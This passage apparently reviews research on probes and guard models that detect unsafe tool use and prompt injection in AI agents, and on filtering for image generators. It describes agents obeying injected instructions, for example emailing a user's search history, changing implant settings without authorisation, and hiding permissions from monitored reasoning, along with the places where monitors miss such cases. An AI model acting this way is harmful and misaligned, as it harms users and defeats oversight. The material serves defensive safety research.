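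Jiao and Anderson call this unsafe tool use, meaning an action that doesn't fit the tool it calls, the agent's permissions, or the source of the instruction it follows. The term also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. Harmful content, by contrast, is visible in the request or the action itself, as when a user asks how to turn a drone into a weapon. Guards for chat messages learn mainly from harmful content, and nothing in the invoice case resembles it.

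### Matched pairs: the verdict and the activations

Jiao and Anderson tested whether guard models can detect unsafe tool use by comparing pairs of trajectories that differ as little as possible. They took 180 pairs from TraceSafe, a benchmark of tool-calling trajectories. In one pair, the agent logs in to a user's Twitter account. The safe version describes the login tool's two inputs as a username and a password. The unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" and describes neither, so nothing shows which input takes the password. The eight messages, the other 31 tool descriptions and the final call are the same in both versions.

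The harmful-content data consists of 258 pairs from HAICOSYSTEM, a collection of simulated agent runs. Both runs in a pair have the same scenario and tools, but only one contains harmful content.

They measured rank accuracy, the share of pairs in which the unsafe trajectory gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. They first used each guard model's own verdict as the score, taking its score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". All three guard models had a rank accuracy above 0.7 on harmful content, but were at chance or below on unsafe tool use.

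The activations gave a very different result. At each layer, Jiao and Anderson subtracted the safe member's last-token activation from the unsafe member's and averaged the differences over the pairs to get a direction v, the reverse of a safety direction. They then scored other pairs by how far each trajectory's activation lay along v. Rank accuracy on unsafe tool use reached 0.94 inside the guard models and 0.98 inside the general-purpose language models they were built on. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell toward the last layer, which produces the verdict.

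To test whether the direction v responds to any badly described tool, even one the agent doesn't use, the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never calls. In Qwen3-4B, rank accuracy against the unedited trajectory fell from 0.98 to 0.54, close to chance.

The comparison between verdict and activations isn't quite even, though. Jiao and Anderson computed v from labelled pairs of this kind, whereas the guard models' developers may never have meant a vague tool description to count as unsafe. Verdicts no better than chance could therefore reflect a different policy as much as a lost signal. The pairs also all concern badly described tools, and unlike the invoice case, none isolates a missing permission.

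### Separate directions for content and tool use

Jiao and Anderson found that the directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity near zero in most layers of both language models they tested. Noise in the directions would also produce a cosine near zero, so they split each set of pairs in half and computed a direction from each half. The two directions from the same set agreed well, with a cosine of up to 0.81 in Qwen3-4B and 0.87 in Llama-3.1-8B.

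The two sets of pairs came from different benchmarks, which alone could make the directions differ, so Jiao and Anderson repeated the comparison within one benchmark, ATBench. They first removed the direction that separates all unsafe trajectories from safe ones. Classifiers for each kind of risk then had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78 on that kind and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other.

Removing a shared direction can by itself produce scores below 0.5, so those scores don't establish that the two risks are opposites. Suppose unsafe tool use shifts the activations by (1, 0) and harmful content shifts them by (0, 1). The two shifts are perpendicular, and their average is (0.5, 0.5). Removing that direction from both leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which are exact opposites. The scores of 0.75 to 0.78 are more informative, because if both risks shared one direction, removing it would have left little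 to detect.

A single linear probe can still detect both risks. In the example, weights of (1, 1) raise the score for either shift. But the training data must contain both kinds of harm, because training only on harmful content does not teach the probe to put weight on the other direction.

### TACIT on familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks

Jiao and Anderson used these findings to build TACIT, the separate-model guard for agents introduced earlier. Its basic version applies a linear probe to a single layer (layer 22 of 36 on Qwen3-4B). The probe's input is the last token's activation concatenated with the mean activation over all tokens, so the probe has only 5,121 parameters. A refined version combines selected activations from many layers.

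TACIT was trained on six benchmarks with a total of 9,487 trajectories, 3,996 of them unsafe. The linear probe averaged a macro-F1 of 80.7, and the refined version reached 86.2. The best open guard, AgentDoG-4B, a language model fine-tuned to judge agent trajectories, averaged 62.3.

The first two columns of scores in the table cover test trajectories from benchmarks that TACIT trained on. For the last two columns, Jiao and Anderson left each benchmark out of TACIT's training and tested both guards on all of that benchmark's trajectories.

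| Benchmark | AgentDoG-4B | TACIT, refined | AgentDoG-4B, all trajectories | TACIT, benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 92.7 | 97.0 | 91.7 | 89.4 |
| TraceSafe | 44.7 | 86.5 | 43.3 | 48.3 |
| ATBench | 63.3 | 94.5 | 61.3 | 58.7 |
| ASSEBench | 81.4 | 89.8 | 79.4 | 84.3 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 43.3 | 72.7 | 49.3 | 57.3 |
| AgentDojo | 48.2 | 76.9 | 41.5 | 56.2 |
| Average | 62.3 | 86.2 | 61.1 | 65.7 |

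Most of TACIT's lead on familiar benchmarks comes from its training data. Jiao and Anderson fully fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the same trajectories to write "safe" or "unsafe", and it averaged 84.2. On Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning slightly outperformed the refined version of TACIT, 85.8 to 85.4. Using activations mainly saves time. The linear probe took 0.36 hours to train, compared with 2.11 for fine-tuning, and TACIT needs 40 milliseconds per trajectory, compared with 53 for AgentDoG and 215 for Qwen3Guard-4B.

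When the test benchmark is left out of the probe's training, TACIT's average drops by about 20 points, and its lead over AgentDoG shrinks to 4.6 points. This better estimates how it would do on an agent with new tools and new kinds of risk. On TraceSafe, TACIT scores 48.3, no better than a coin flip, which would score about 50 because the trajectories are almost evenly divided between safe and unsafe. Yet the pairs with a rank accuracy of 0.98 came from two of TraceSafe's twelve attack categories and used the same language model. So the activations contain at least part of the distinction between safe and unsafe trajectories, but a probe trained on the other five benchmarks doesn't detect it.

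Macro-F1 depends on a threshold, so some of the loss may come from a shift in scores on the new benchmark rather than a worse ranking. Either way, an operator needs labelled trajectories from their own agent before relying on a guard like this.

### Trajectories from agents the guard can't access

OpenAgentSafety is the closest test of a guard that runs on a separate model from the agent. Its 1,298 trajectories come from five other agents working with real tools, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, which newer models have since replaced. TACIT's linear probe scored 67.9 using Qwen3-4B's internal representations and 67.5 using Llama-3.1-8B's, more than 24 points above the best open guard.

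But that version had trained on other OpenAgentSafety trajectories. Without that benchmark in its training data, the refined version scored 57.3 on Qwen3-4B and 60.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, where chance is again about 50. A guard can therefore detect some unsafe actions by an agent whose activations it can't access, even on unfamiliar tasks, but it misses too many unsafe actions or flags too many safe ones to be the only safeguard.

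TACIT can also score a trajectory as it unfolds, because each token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. Jiao and Anderson describe an agent that looks up a user's note about a budget. The note contains an instruction to email a week of the user's search history to an outside address, and the agent complies. TACIT's score rose from 0.31 after the user's request to 0.98 after the agent searched the notes, well before it sent the email.

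In a second case, a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changes them without authorisation. TACIT's score is already 0.81 after the request, before the agent has done anything. An agent that was about to refer the patient to a doctor would have set off the same alarm. An early score can reflect how risky the topic is rather than what the agent will do.

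### Injection probes that learn the shape of a conversation

An operator who hosts the agent can instead apply a probe to the agent's own activations. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests such a probe in AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel booking, office work and the messaging service Slack. The probe predicts, just before each of the agent's replies, whether the latest tool result contains an injection. Across eight models of 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, applications and system prompts that were all absent from training.

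Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that a classifier can come close to such scores without any activations. Their baseline uses four numbers that describe the position in the conversation, such as how many messages have come before, and three text lengths. Its AUROC on the usual test ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 across six agents.

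The cause is the choice of harmless examples. In the usual test, they come from the same attacked runs as the harmful ones, either before the injection arrives or after the agent has moved on to another tool result. AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable moments and usually lengthen the tool result, so position and length reveal which examples are harmful.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) gave an earlier warning about a probe for an agent that works from screenshots of web pages. The probe separated screenshots with a malicious banner from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998, but couldn't reliably tell that banner from one with gibberish in the same place. The test used only 20 trajectories, too few to show that the probe ignores the banner's meaning altogether.

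Dong and colleagues argue that such shortcuts matter less with more training data, because the gap between training and held-out AUROC narrowed as they added examples. But a shortcut that works equally well on both sets, such as position in the conversation, doesn't widen this gap.

### Matched harmless examples

Kale and Vishwanath test a probe on several versions of the same moment in the same task. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill. The file with the bill also contains an injection, in a formatted block that addresses the agent and carries the user's name as a signature. It asks for a transfer to the attacker's account. There are four variants:

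- The clean twin is the same file without the injection.
- The look-alike has the same formatted block, but the message inside is a harmless notice that a planning review has moved to Friday.
- The harmless instruction is a plain sentence for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- The plain-text attack is the attacker's request without the formatting.

Only the last of these should raise an alarm. Kale and Vishwanath trained the same kind of classifier twice, once on the usual data and once with extra examples. The extra examples were complete runs without an attack (which contain the clean twins), look-alikes, and plain-text attacks. The table gives the share of cases flagged at a threshold of 0.5, as the median across the six agents.

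| What the agent has just read | Familiar applications, usual data | Familiar applications, matched data | New applications, usual data | New applications, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the false alarm rate on clean twins, which contain no injection, fell from 41–80% to 4–27%, depending on the agent. In products that send every flagged item to a slower second check, each false alarm adds delay and costs money.

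The extra examples have to come from the same moments as the attacks. In a separate comparison, adding clean twins cut the share of clean twins that the probe flagged from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of harmless moments from other points in the conversation cut it only to 45%. However, adding only clean twins did little to stop the probe from flagging look-alikes, and it still flagged 89% of them.

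The fix reduces detection in new applications, where the probe caught only 58% of plain-text attacks. Its scores were lower there overall, but it still ranked these attacks above their matching clean examples slightly better than the classifier trained on the usual data did, so a lower threshold would catch some of the missed attacks. The fix also depends partly on the formatting of the training examples. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack formats, the probe flagged a median of 49% of them in familiar applications.

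### Lessons for a separate-model guard

Position and length are properties of the transcript, so a probe can exploit them in the activations of any model that processes it. This could explain one of the most encouraging results for separate-model guards. Dong and colleagues ran trajectories from other agents through Qwen3-8B and applied the probe they had trained on that model. It did about as well as each agent's own probe, which suggests that a probe on a small open model could detect injections in a closed agent's trajectories. But they used the usual harmless examples, and two probes that both relied on position would also perform similarly. Repeating the test with clean twins would show how much of the result still holds.

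TACIT needs a similar check, because Jiao and Anderson controlled for shortcuts in their matched pairs but not in the six benchmarks. In AgentDojo, a trajectory is unsafe if the agent completes the attacker's task. This usually takes extra tool calls, so unsafe trajectories may be longer. A classifier trained only on lengths and message counts would take minutes to fit and would show how much of TACIT's score those two features explain.

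For the invoice case, the matching safe example is a trajectory with the same payment call in which the user authorised the payment. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built a benchmark from such pairs in *The Agent Knew*. Each of its 24 task templates has two versions that differ in one fact that determines whether the agent may act, such as a line in a policy. They trained a probe on the agent's activations, using the authorised version of each action as a harmless example. The probe flagged 84% to 98% of violations just before the call, but it also flagged 7% to 14% of the same actions when the agent had permission.

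*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* shows what can happen when a probe's training data contains no permitted actions. In its scenarios, one agent presses another to reveal a secret that the operator has told it to keep. The probe learned to recognise the call that reveals the secret, but when the agent had just read the secret, the probe flagged 97% to 100% of disclosures, including those the operator's rule allowed. An operator who used the probe to enforce permissions would block much legitimate work.

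In both studies, the text contains much of the same information as the activations. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on test episodes with Qwen3-32B, a word-count classifier trained on the same examples had 0.96, and a language model that judged the text without any training examples had 0.75. Fayyazi and colleagues found that a language model reading the agent's history and written reasoning had an AUROC 0.022 higher than their probe's. This is encouraging for separate-model guards, since whether an agent has permission is usually stated in the trajectory. The word-count check recommended earlier is also worth running on agents, because comparing a probe only with a monitor given no training examples overstates the value of the activations.

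A text classifier can be less portable than a probe. Kale and Vishwanath trained a word-count filter on their matched data and applied it to new applications without changing its threshold. It caught a median of 38% of successful attacks, compared with 82% for their probe. With a threshold set on each new application's own traffic, the filter caught 87% and the probe 74%.

### What the trajectory leaves out

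A guard that runs on a separate model can read the agent's trajectory but not the agent's internal state. Suppose two agents have had identical conversations and have just read the same email containing injected instructions, but only one is about to follow them. The guard must give both agents the same score because it sees the same text.

Agents differ widely in how often attacks succeed against them. In the hardest AgentDojo settings that Dong and colleagues tried, attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B 47.2% of the time and against Gemma-4-31B 6.9% of the time. A score that correctly estimates the danger for one agent is badly wrong for the other. This difference shows up in the next call the agent proposes, so a separate-model guard should include that call when it scores the trajectory, and should do so before the call runs.

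Access to the agent's activations doesn't automatically solve this problem. Dong and colleagues' probes detect whether an agent has read an injection, not whether it will follow it. On Qwen3-8B, their probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on rewritten injections that had compromised the agent. Predicting whether the agent will follow an injection requires a probe trained on what the agent did next.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) measured how much an outside model misses on a simpler task, predicting whether a language model would answer a question correctly. They compared probes that used the model's own activations with probes that used those of another model of similar size. Overall, the two kinds of probe did about equally well, partly because models tend to get the same questions right. On factual questions where the two models differed, using the model's own activations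 gave an advantage of about 5%, but on mathematics it gave none. In a related test, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that a second language model learned to predict a model's behaviour as well as the model itself did.

For an agent, the equivalent of a factual disagreement would be getting an account number or file path wrong when the guard's model would get it right, or the reverse. The average loss from using an outside model may be small, but the loss occurs in cases like these.

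The agent's uncertainty can also be missing from the transcript. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, tried to detect incorrect tool calls. One of their signals is the average entropy of the tokens in the call. For a single token, it is

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over every possible token and p is the probability the agent gives it. An agent that is certain of the next token has an entropy of 0, and one that is split evenly between two has an entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.69.

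The study compared entropy with probes trained on the agent's own activations, using only runs without attacks. For Qwen2.5-14B, on attacks that tried to override the system's instructions, entropy had an AUROC of 0.758 and the probe had 0.431, which is worse than guessing. Of 72 comparisons between probes and simple uncertainty scores, six showed a statistically significant difference. All six were for this model and this attack, and all favoured the uncertainty scores. The probes used only the last layer, so probes on a middle layer might have done better.

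Entropy requires the agent's token probabilities, which a transcript doesn't include. A guard outside the agent can instead estimate uncertainty by running the agent several times on the same step and measuring how often the proposed calls agree. With four samples, this method had an AUROC of 0.730 in the same test, but it requires three extra runs of the agent for each step.

An outside guard is weakest when the agent leaves something out of its written reasoning. Fayyazi and colleagues also predicted whether an agent would later misreport an unauthorised action. When they pressed agents to keep permissions out of their monitored reasoning, probes on the agent's activations had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for a language model that relied on the written reasoning. An anchored probe wouldn't help a guard that has only the transcript, because the probe also needs the acting agent's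 activations.

Even operators who host the agent may need extra computation to get those activations. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of tool-calling errors in 18 models, used vLLM, a fast program for running language models. vLLM exposed only the last layer's activations, so the researchers had to run every prompt and response through a slower version of the model to collect the rest. An operator in that position needs an extra forward pass either way, and might as well consider a different model for the guard.

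Jiao and Anderson already have most of what they need to measure directly how much the agent's own activations help. Their AgentDojo trajectories come from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same two models TACIT runs on. They could cut off each trajectory just before the agent obeys or ignores the injection. Otherwise, any unsafe call would already be in the text, where either model could detect it. They could then score both agents' trajectories with both models and use the formula proposed earlier for shared encoders to calculate the average advantage of using the agent's own model.

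## Setting thresholds and combining the guard with other checks

Benchmarks contain many harmful prompts, but nearly all prompts sent to a public service are harmless. A false alarm rate that looks small on a benchmark can therefore produce far more mistaken flags than correct ones there.

### Why false alarms dominate

Suppose an image service receives one million prompts and 1% of them are unsafe, which leaves 990,000 harmless ones. In *InGuard*, the prompt classifier on the separate mE5 encoder flagged 8.01% of harmless test prompts, and the classifiers on the encoders of HunyuanImage-2.1 and FLUX.2-klein flagged 4.94%. At those rates, the service would flag

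990,000 × 8.01% ≈ 79,300 or 990,000 × 4.94% ≈ 48,900

harmless prompts. Even if the better classifier also caught all 10,000 unsafe prompts, only 17% of its flags would be correct.

That share, the guard's precision, depends on how common harm is:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of prompts that are unsafe, R is recall and F is the false alarm rate. With a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 4.94%, precision is 95% when half the prompts are unsafe, 16% when 1% are, and 2% when 0.1% are. InGuard's test set is close to the first case, since 43% to 56% of its prompts gave an unsafe picture without a guard.

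For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate has to fall to about 0.96% when 1% of prompts are unsafe, and to about 0.095% when 0.1% are unsafe.

The rates of 8.01% and 4.94% may overstate the problem, because some of the harmless test prompts are meant to resemble harmful ones. To find out, an operator has to run the guard on the service's own traffic.

### Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic

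An operator can decide how many refusals are tolerable and set the threshold to match. Cunningham and colleagues guard Anthropic's language model Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set their thresholds so that a classifier flags 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They then ran the finished system for a month as a shadow deployment, in which a guard scores real traffic without affecting the answers. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. An image service probably won't match this low rate on nudity or violence, which are much closer to what ordinary users ask for.

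Li and colleagues set the threshold with a separate set of harmless prompts that they don't use for training. For a new prompt, they compute

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of harmless prompts in the set and k is how many of them score at least as high as the new one. The guard blocks the prompt if p is no greater than a chosen level α. With n = 200 and α = 7.5%, it blocks a prompt when at most 14 of the 200 score as high. The false alarm rate then stays below α on average, provided that the service's harmless prompts resemble those in the set. The actual rate averaged 4.2%.

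With 200 prompts, p can't go below 1/201, or about 0.5%, so you can't set the method's false alarm rate to 0.1%. That would take at least 999 prompts, and many more for a stable threshold.

Kramár and colleagues instead weight each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted average error on validation data. Their probes look for requests to help with cyberattacks. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

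These weights apply to error rates, so the relative weight of a single false alarm and a single missed attack also depends on how common attacks are. If 1% of prompts are attacks, there are 99 harmless prompts for each attack, so weighting the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate makes one missed attack count as much as about ten false alarms (99 / 10 = 9.9). If 0.1% are attacks, the same weights make one missed attack count as much as about 100 false alarms. An operator should decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack, then work out the weights from the share of prompts that are attacks.

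The weight given to missed attacks strongly affects both kinds of error. Kramár and colleagues first set it to 1. At that weight, the probe they eventually selected raised false alarms on 0.21% of ordinary prompts, but missed 16.7% of short attacks and 39.4% of attacks spread over several turns. With a weight of 5, false alarms rose to 0.7%, and the misses fell to 8.6% and 26.3%.

Anthropic describes the same decision as choosing a "safety margin" around harmful requests. A wider margin gives more confidence that the classifiers will catch harmful requests, but it also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

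### What to do with a flag

A service that refuses every flagged prompt needs a very low false alarm rate, but one that responds to flags more mildly can tolerate a higher rate. In Fable 5, for example, a flag on a biology question switches the user to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer, though a worse one if the flag was mistaken. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut these switches by about 85%. Fable 5 also sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic.

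An image generator has another option, which is to change the prompt's embedding and draw a safer picture. InGuard's method for this is called SAGE. It starts from 34 concepts, such as "blood" or "full frontal nudity", in English and Chinese. When the prompt classifier flags a risk, SAGE takes the vectors of the matching concepts as the columns of a matrix C and computes

P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ.

Multiplying a token's vector by (I − P) removes the part that lies along the concepts. SAGE then has to decide which tokens to change. It replaces each token in turn, encodes the prompt again, and measures how much of the new prompt vector lies outside the concept directions. If this amount is unusually large, the missing token probably carried the concept. With rᵢ as the amount for token i divided by the average for the others, the new vector is

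γᵢ = sigmoid((rᵢ − 1 − α) / τ), new pᵢ = (1 − γᵢ)pᵢ + γᵢp̂ᵢ,

where p̂ᵢ is the token's vector with the concept removed, α sets how large rᵢ must be, and τ sets how gradually the change sets in. If a token's vector is (3, 4) and the concept lies along the first axis, p̂ is (0, 4). A γ of 0.5 gives (1.5, 4), and a γ of 0.9 gives (0.3, 4). (The full method also projects the vector onto the rest of the prompt's meaning before removing the concept.)

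SAGE made 67.6% of the unsafe pictures from flagged prompts safe on FLUX.2-klein, but only 29.9% on HunyuanImage-2.1. It also noticeably altered 1.2% to 7.5% of the harmless pictures from flagged prompts. On all five generators, it did better on both measures than SAFREE, an earlier method that either fully edits a token or leaves it alone.

Even on the best generator, about a third of the unsafe pictures stayed unsafe, so a service that edits embeddings needs another check afterwards. Any safe picture counts as a success, even if it loses other things the user asked for. The classifier gives each prompt only one character label, so editing a request for both Elsa and Doraemon may remove one and keep the other. Editing also adds computation, since a flagged prompt of 50 tokens needs about 50 more passes through the text encoder.

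### A cheap probe first, a larger classifier second

The guard can also send flagged requests to a slower, more accurate check. Lowering the threshold on the first check then adds computation instead of refusals.

In the earlier example, suppose the first check catches 95% of the 10,000 unsafe prompts and flags 4.94% of the harmless ones. About 58,400 prompts, or 5.8% of the total, go to the second check. If that check catches 95% of the unsafe prompts it receives and flags 2% of the harmless ones, the service refuses about 9,000 unsafe prompts and 980 harmless ones. Precision rises from 16% to 90%, while recall falls from 95% to about 90%.

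The second check's 2% false alarm rate has to be measured on prompts that the first check flagged. The harmless prompts in that group are the hardest to classify, so a classifier with a 2% false alarm rate on ordinary traffic may do much worse on them. A second check helps most when its mistakes differ from the first one's.

Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier differ in this way. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the scores of their probe were less correlated with those of a fine-tuned classifier than the scores of two such classifiers were with each other. Averaging the probe with the classifier blocked more attacks than either did alone. Their final system therefore keeps the probe's score in the second stage:

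z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier,

where each z is a score before the sigmoid. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so a threshold of 0 lets the exchange continue.

The probe scores Claude's answer as Claude writes it, so a single misleading token could cut off a harmless conversation. To prevent this, training averages the scores over 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, which is too low to raise an alarm. Training also gives more weight to the moments with the highest scores, which are the most likely to cause false alarms in harmless conversations. This weighting also lets the probe give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful conversation without a penalty.

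An earlier version used two text classifiers. The first was about a third the size of the second and sent it about 10% of exchanges. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, the average was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it from the first stage. The probe uses almost no computation and sends 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, so the average falls to about 0.055 units. That is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% more computation.

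The next table compares four generations of the system. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
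| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost figures are convincing, but there is too little data to rank the systems by vulnerabilities. The last system's rate comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of the other three systems. Still, the large cost saving didn't cause an obvious loss of protection. The probe flagged more harmless science questions than the text classifiers did, but this matters less when a flag only triggers a second check.

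Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares Flash with a plain linear probe and the probe they selected, which computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

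| Error | Linear probe, mean pooling | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless cybersecurity questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
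| Missed attacks, rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted average of all errors | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The selected probe and Flash have different weaknesses, so combining them works well. The lowest error came from sending about 8% of prompts to Flash. A cheaper setting cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and still had a lower error. The confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Neither check is reliable against rewritten attacks, and a prompt the probe scores very low never reaches Flash.

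Saving computation is a weaker reason to use two stages in an image service, because even a large guard adds very little to the computation for one picture. An operator with enough memory could run both checks on every prompt and combine the scores. Two stages make more sense when the second check is slow or expensive, such as a language model that reasons at length or a human reviewer.

### Stopping generation partway

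The prompt alone doesn't determine the picture, so some services also check while the denoiser is running. InGuard estimates the finished latent from an intermediate step, using the formula given earlier, and passes the estimate to an image classifier with 88.6 million parameters.

Such classifiers normally learn from ordinary pictures with three colour channels, which are quite different from latents. InGuard therefore trains its classifier in two stages. The first compresses ordinary photographs into latents and teaches the classifier to reproduce the features that an existing image network computes from the originals. The second trains it on labelled latents from the generator. The first stage helped most when labels were scarce. On Z-Image-Turbo, it raised the average F1 from 86.6% to 90.2% with 5,000 labelled examples, but only from 92.1% to 92.9% with 50,000.

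The check runs after 44% to 50% of the denoising steps, depending on the generator. Its average F1 was 0.26 to 1.71 percentage points lower than that of a classifier run on finished pictures. Blocking a request at the check avoids the remaining 50% to 55.6% of the steps, although *InGuard* doesn't measure how much time this saves.

Li and colleagues stop earlier, after 15 of 50 steps, and use the denoiser's guidance activations instead of an estimated picture. With the false alarm rate fixed at 5%, average recall ranged from 92.4% to 95.8% across five generators. Their method was the best of seven in 37 of 40 tests, but its recall fell to 78.4% in one test, on the MMA-Diffusion prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. After only five steps, recall was already 88.4% for nudity and 85.2% for violence.

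Stopping a request after step 15 cut the median time from 62.4 to 23.5 seconds on Z-Image. Across the five generators, the reduction ranged from 61% to 72%.

| | InGuard's check | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Estimate of the finished latent | Guidance activations |
| Point of decision | After 44–50% of steps | After 30% of steps |
| Labelled examples | 5,000 to 50,000 | 400 per concept |
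| What it learns to predict | Whether the picture is unsafe | Whether the prompt asks for the concept |
| Saving on blocked requests | 50–55.6% of steps | 61–72% of time |

No study has compared the guidance method with InGuard's check directly, and the last row of results comes from different generators. The guidance method is quicker to set up for a new concept, but it works only on generators that use classifier-free guidance, which many fast generators leave out. It also detects unsafe requests more than unsafe results, because Li and colleagues count an unsafe prompt as harmful even if the attack fails. InGuard's check is therefore better suited to a policy on what the generator produces.

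False alarms remain a problem for both methods. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a guard would stop 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless requests in the earlier example. The guidance method needs a separate detector for each concept, and two detectors that each have a 5% rate and make errors independently would together stop 9.75% of harmless requests. After adding 200 harmless prompts that closely resemble banned ones to the training data, Li and colleagues measured false-alarm rates on such prompts of 5.27% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.25% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

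The savings across a whole service are also much smaller than those on a blocked request. If 1% of requests are unsafe and the check stops all of them halfway, total denoising falls by 0.5%, which won't noticeably lower the bill on ordinary traffic. Stopping early is still worthwhile on a service under heavy attack, or to catch unsafe pictures that the prompt check can't predict.

### The whole system against outside filters

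*InGuard* compares its complete system with a pair of outside filters, the mE5 classifier on the prompt and an image classifier on the finished picture. The safety rate is the share of the 10,000 test requests that end without an unsafe picture. Disturbance is the share of harmless requests that the system blocks or whose picture it noticeably changes.

| Generator | Safety, no guard | Safety, outside filters | Safety, InGuard | Disturbance, outside filters | Disturbance, InGuard |
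|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 56.7% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| InternVL-U | 48.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

InGuard's safety rate is between 97.9% and 98.8%, and that of the outside filters is between 97.0% and 98.8%. The safety rates differ clearly only on FLUX.2-klein. InGuard's advantage is its lower disturbance, which is 2.6% to 4.5%, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for the outside filters.

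Blocked requests count as safe, so a system that refused every request would have a safety rate of 100%. The safety rate therefore means little without the disturbance rate.

The thresholds also differ. The outside filter refuses every prompt at pornography level 3 or above and gore level 2 or above, while InGuard edits the embeddings of many of these prompts instead. Some of the gap in disturbance must come from this more lenient policy, which an outside classifier could follow too. A fairer test would give the mE5 classifier the same refusal levels and apply the same embedding edits to the other risky prompts it flags. The comparison shows that the complete system works well, but not that its access to the generator's activations is the reason.

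The disturbance rates look less reassuring when harm is as rare as in the earlier example. On Z-Image-Turbo, about 3.6% of the requests that would have produced an unsafe picture still did so with InGuard. If 10,000 of one million requests would produce unsafe pictures, InGuard would let through about 360 of them and disturb 26,000 harmless requests. The outside filters would let through about 370 and disturb 98,000. Ordinary prompts should cause fewer false alarms than this test set, but even at a tenth of its measured disturbance rate, InGuard would disturb about seven harmless requests for every unsafe picture it let through.

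### When a finished-image check is still necessary

A prompt check can't catch an unsafe picture that comes from a harmless prompt. In *InGuard*, up to 3.2% of the prompts without a gore label gave a gory picture, depending on the generator. Even at a rate of 0.5%, the 990,000 harmless prompts would produce 4,950 unsafe pictures, about half as many as the 10,000 unsafe prompts could produce.

A check during denoising catches some of these, but small areas of blood or a character's exact features may not be clear halfway through, and details can still change in the remaining steps. Services that edit embeddings need to check the finished picture because so many edits fail, and services that accept reference pictures need to check it because the harm may not be in the text. An operator who buys pictures through another company's interface has no other output to check.

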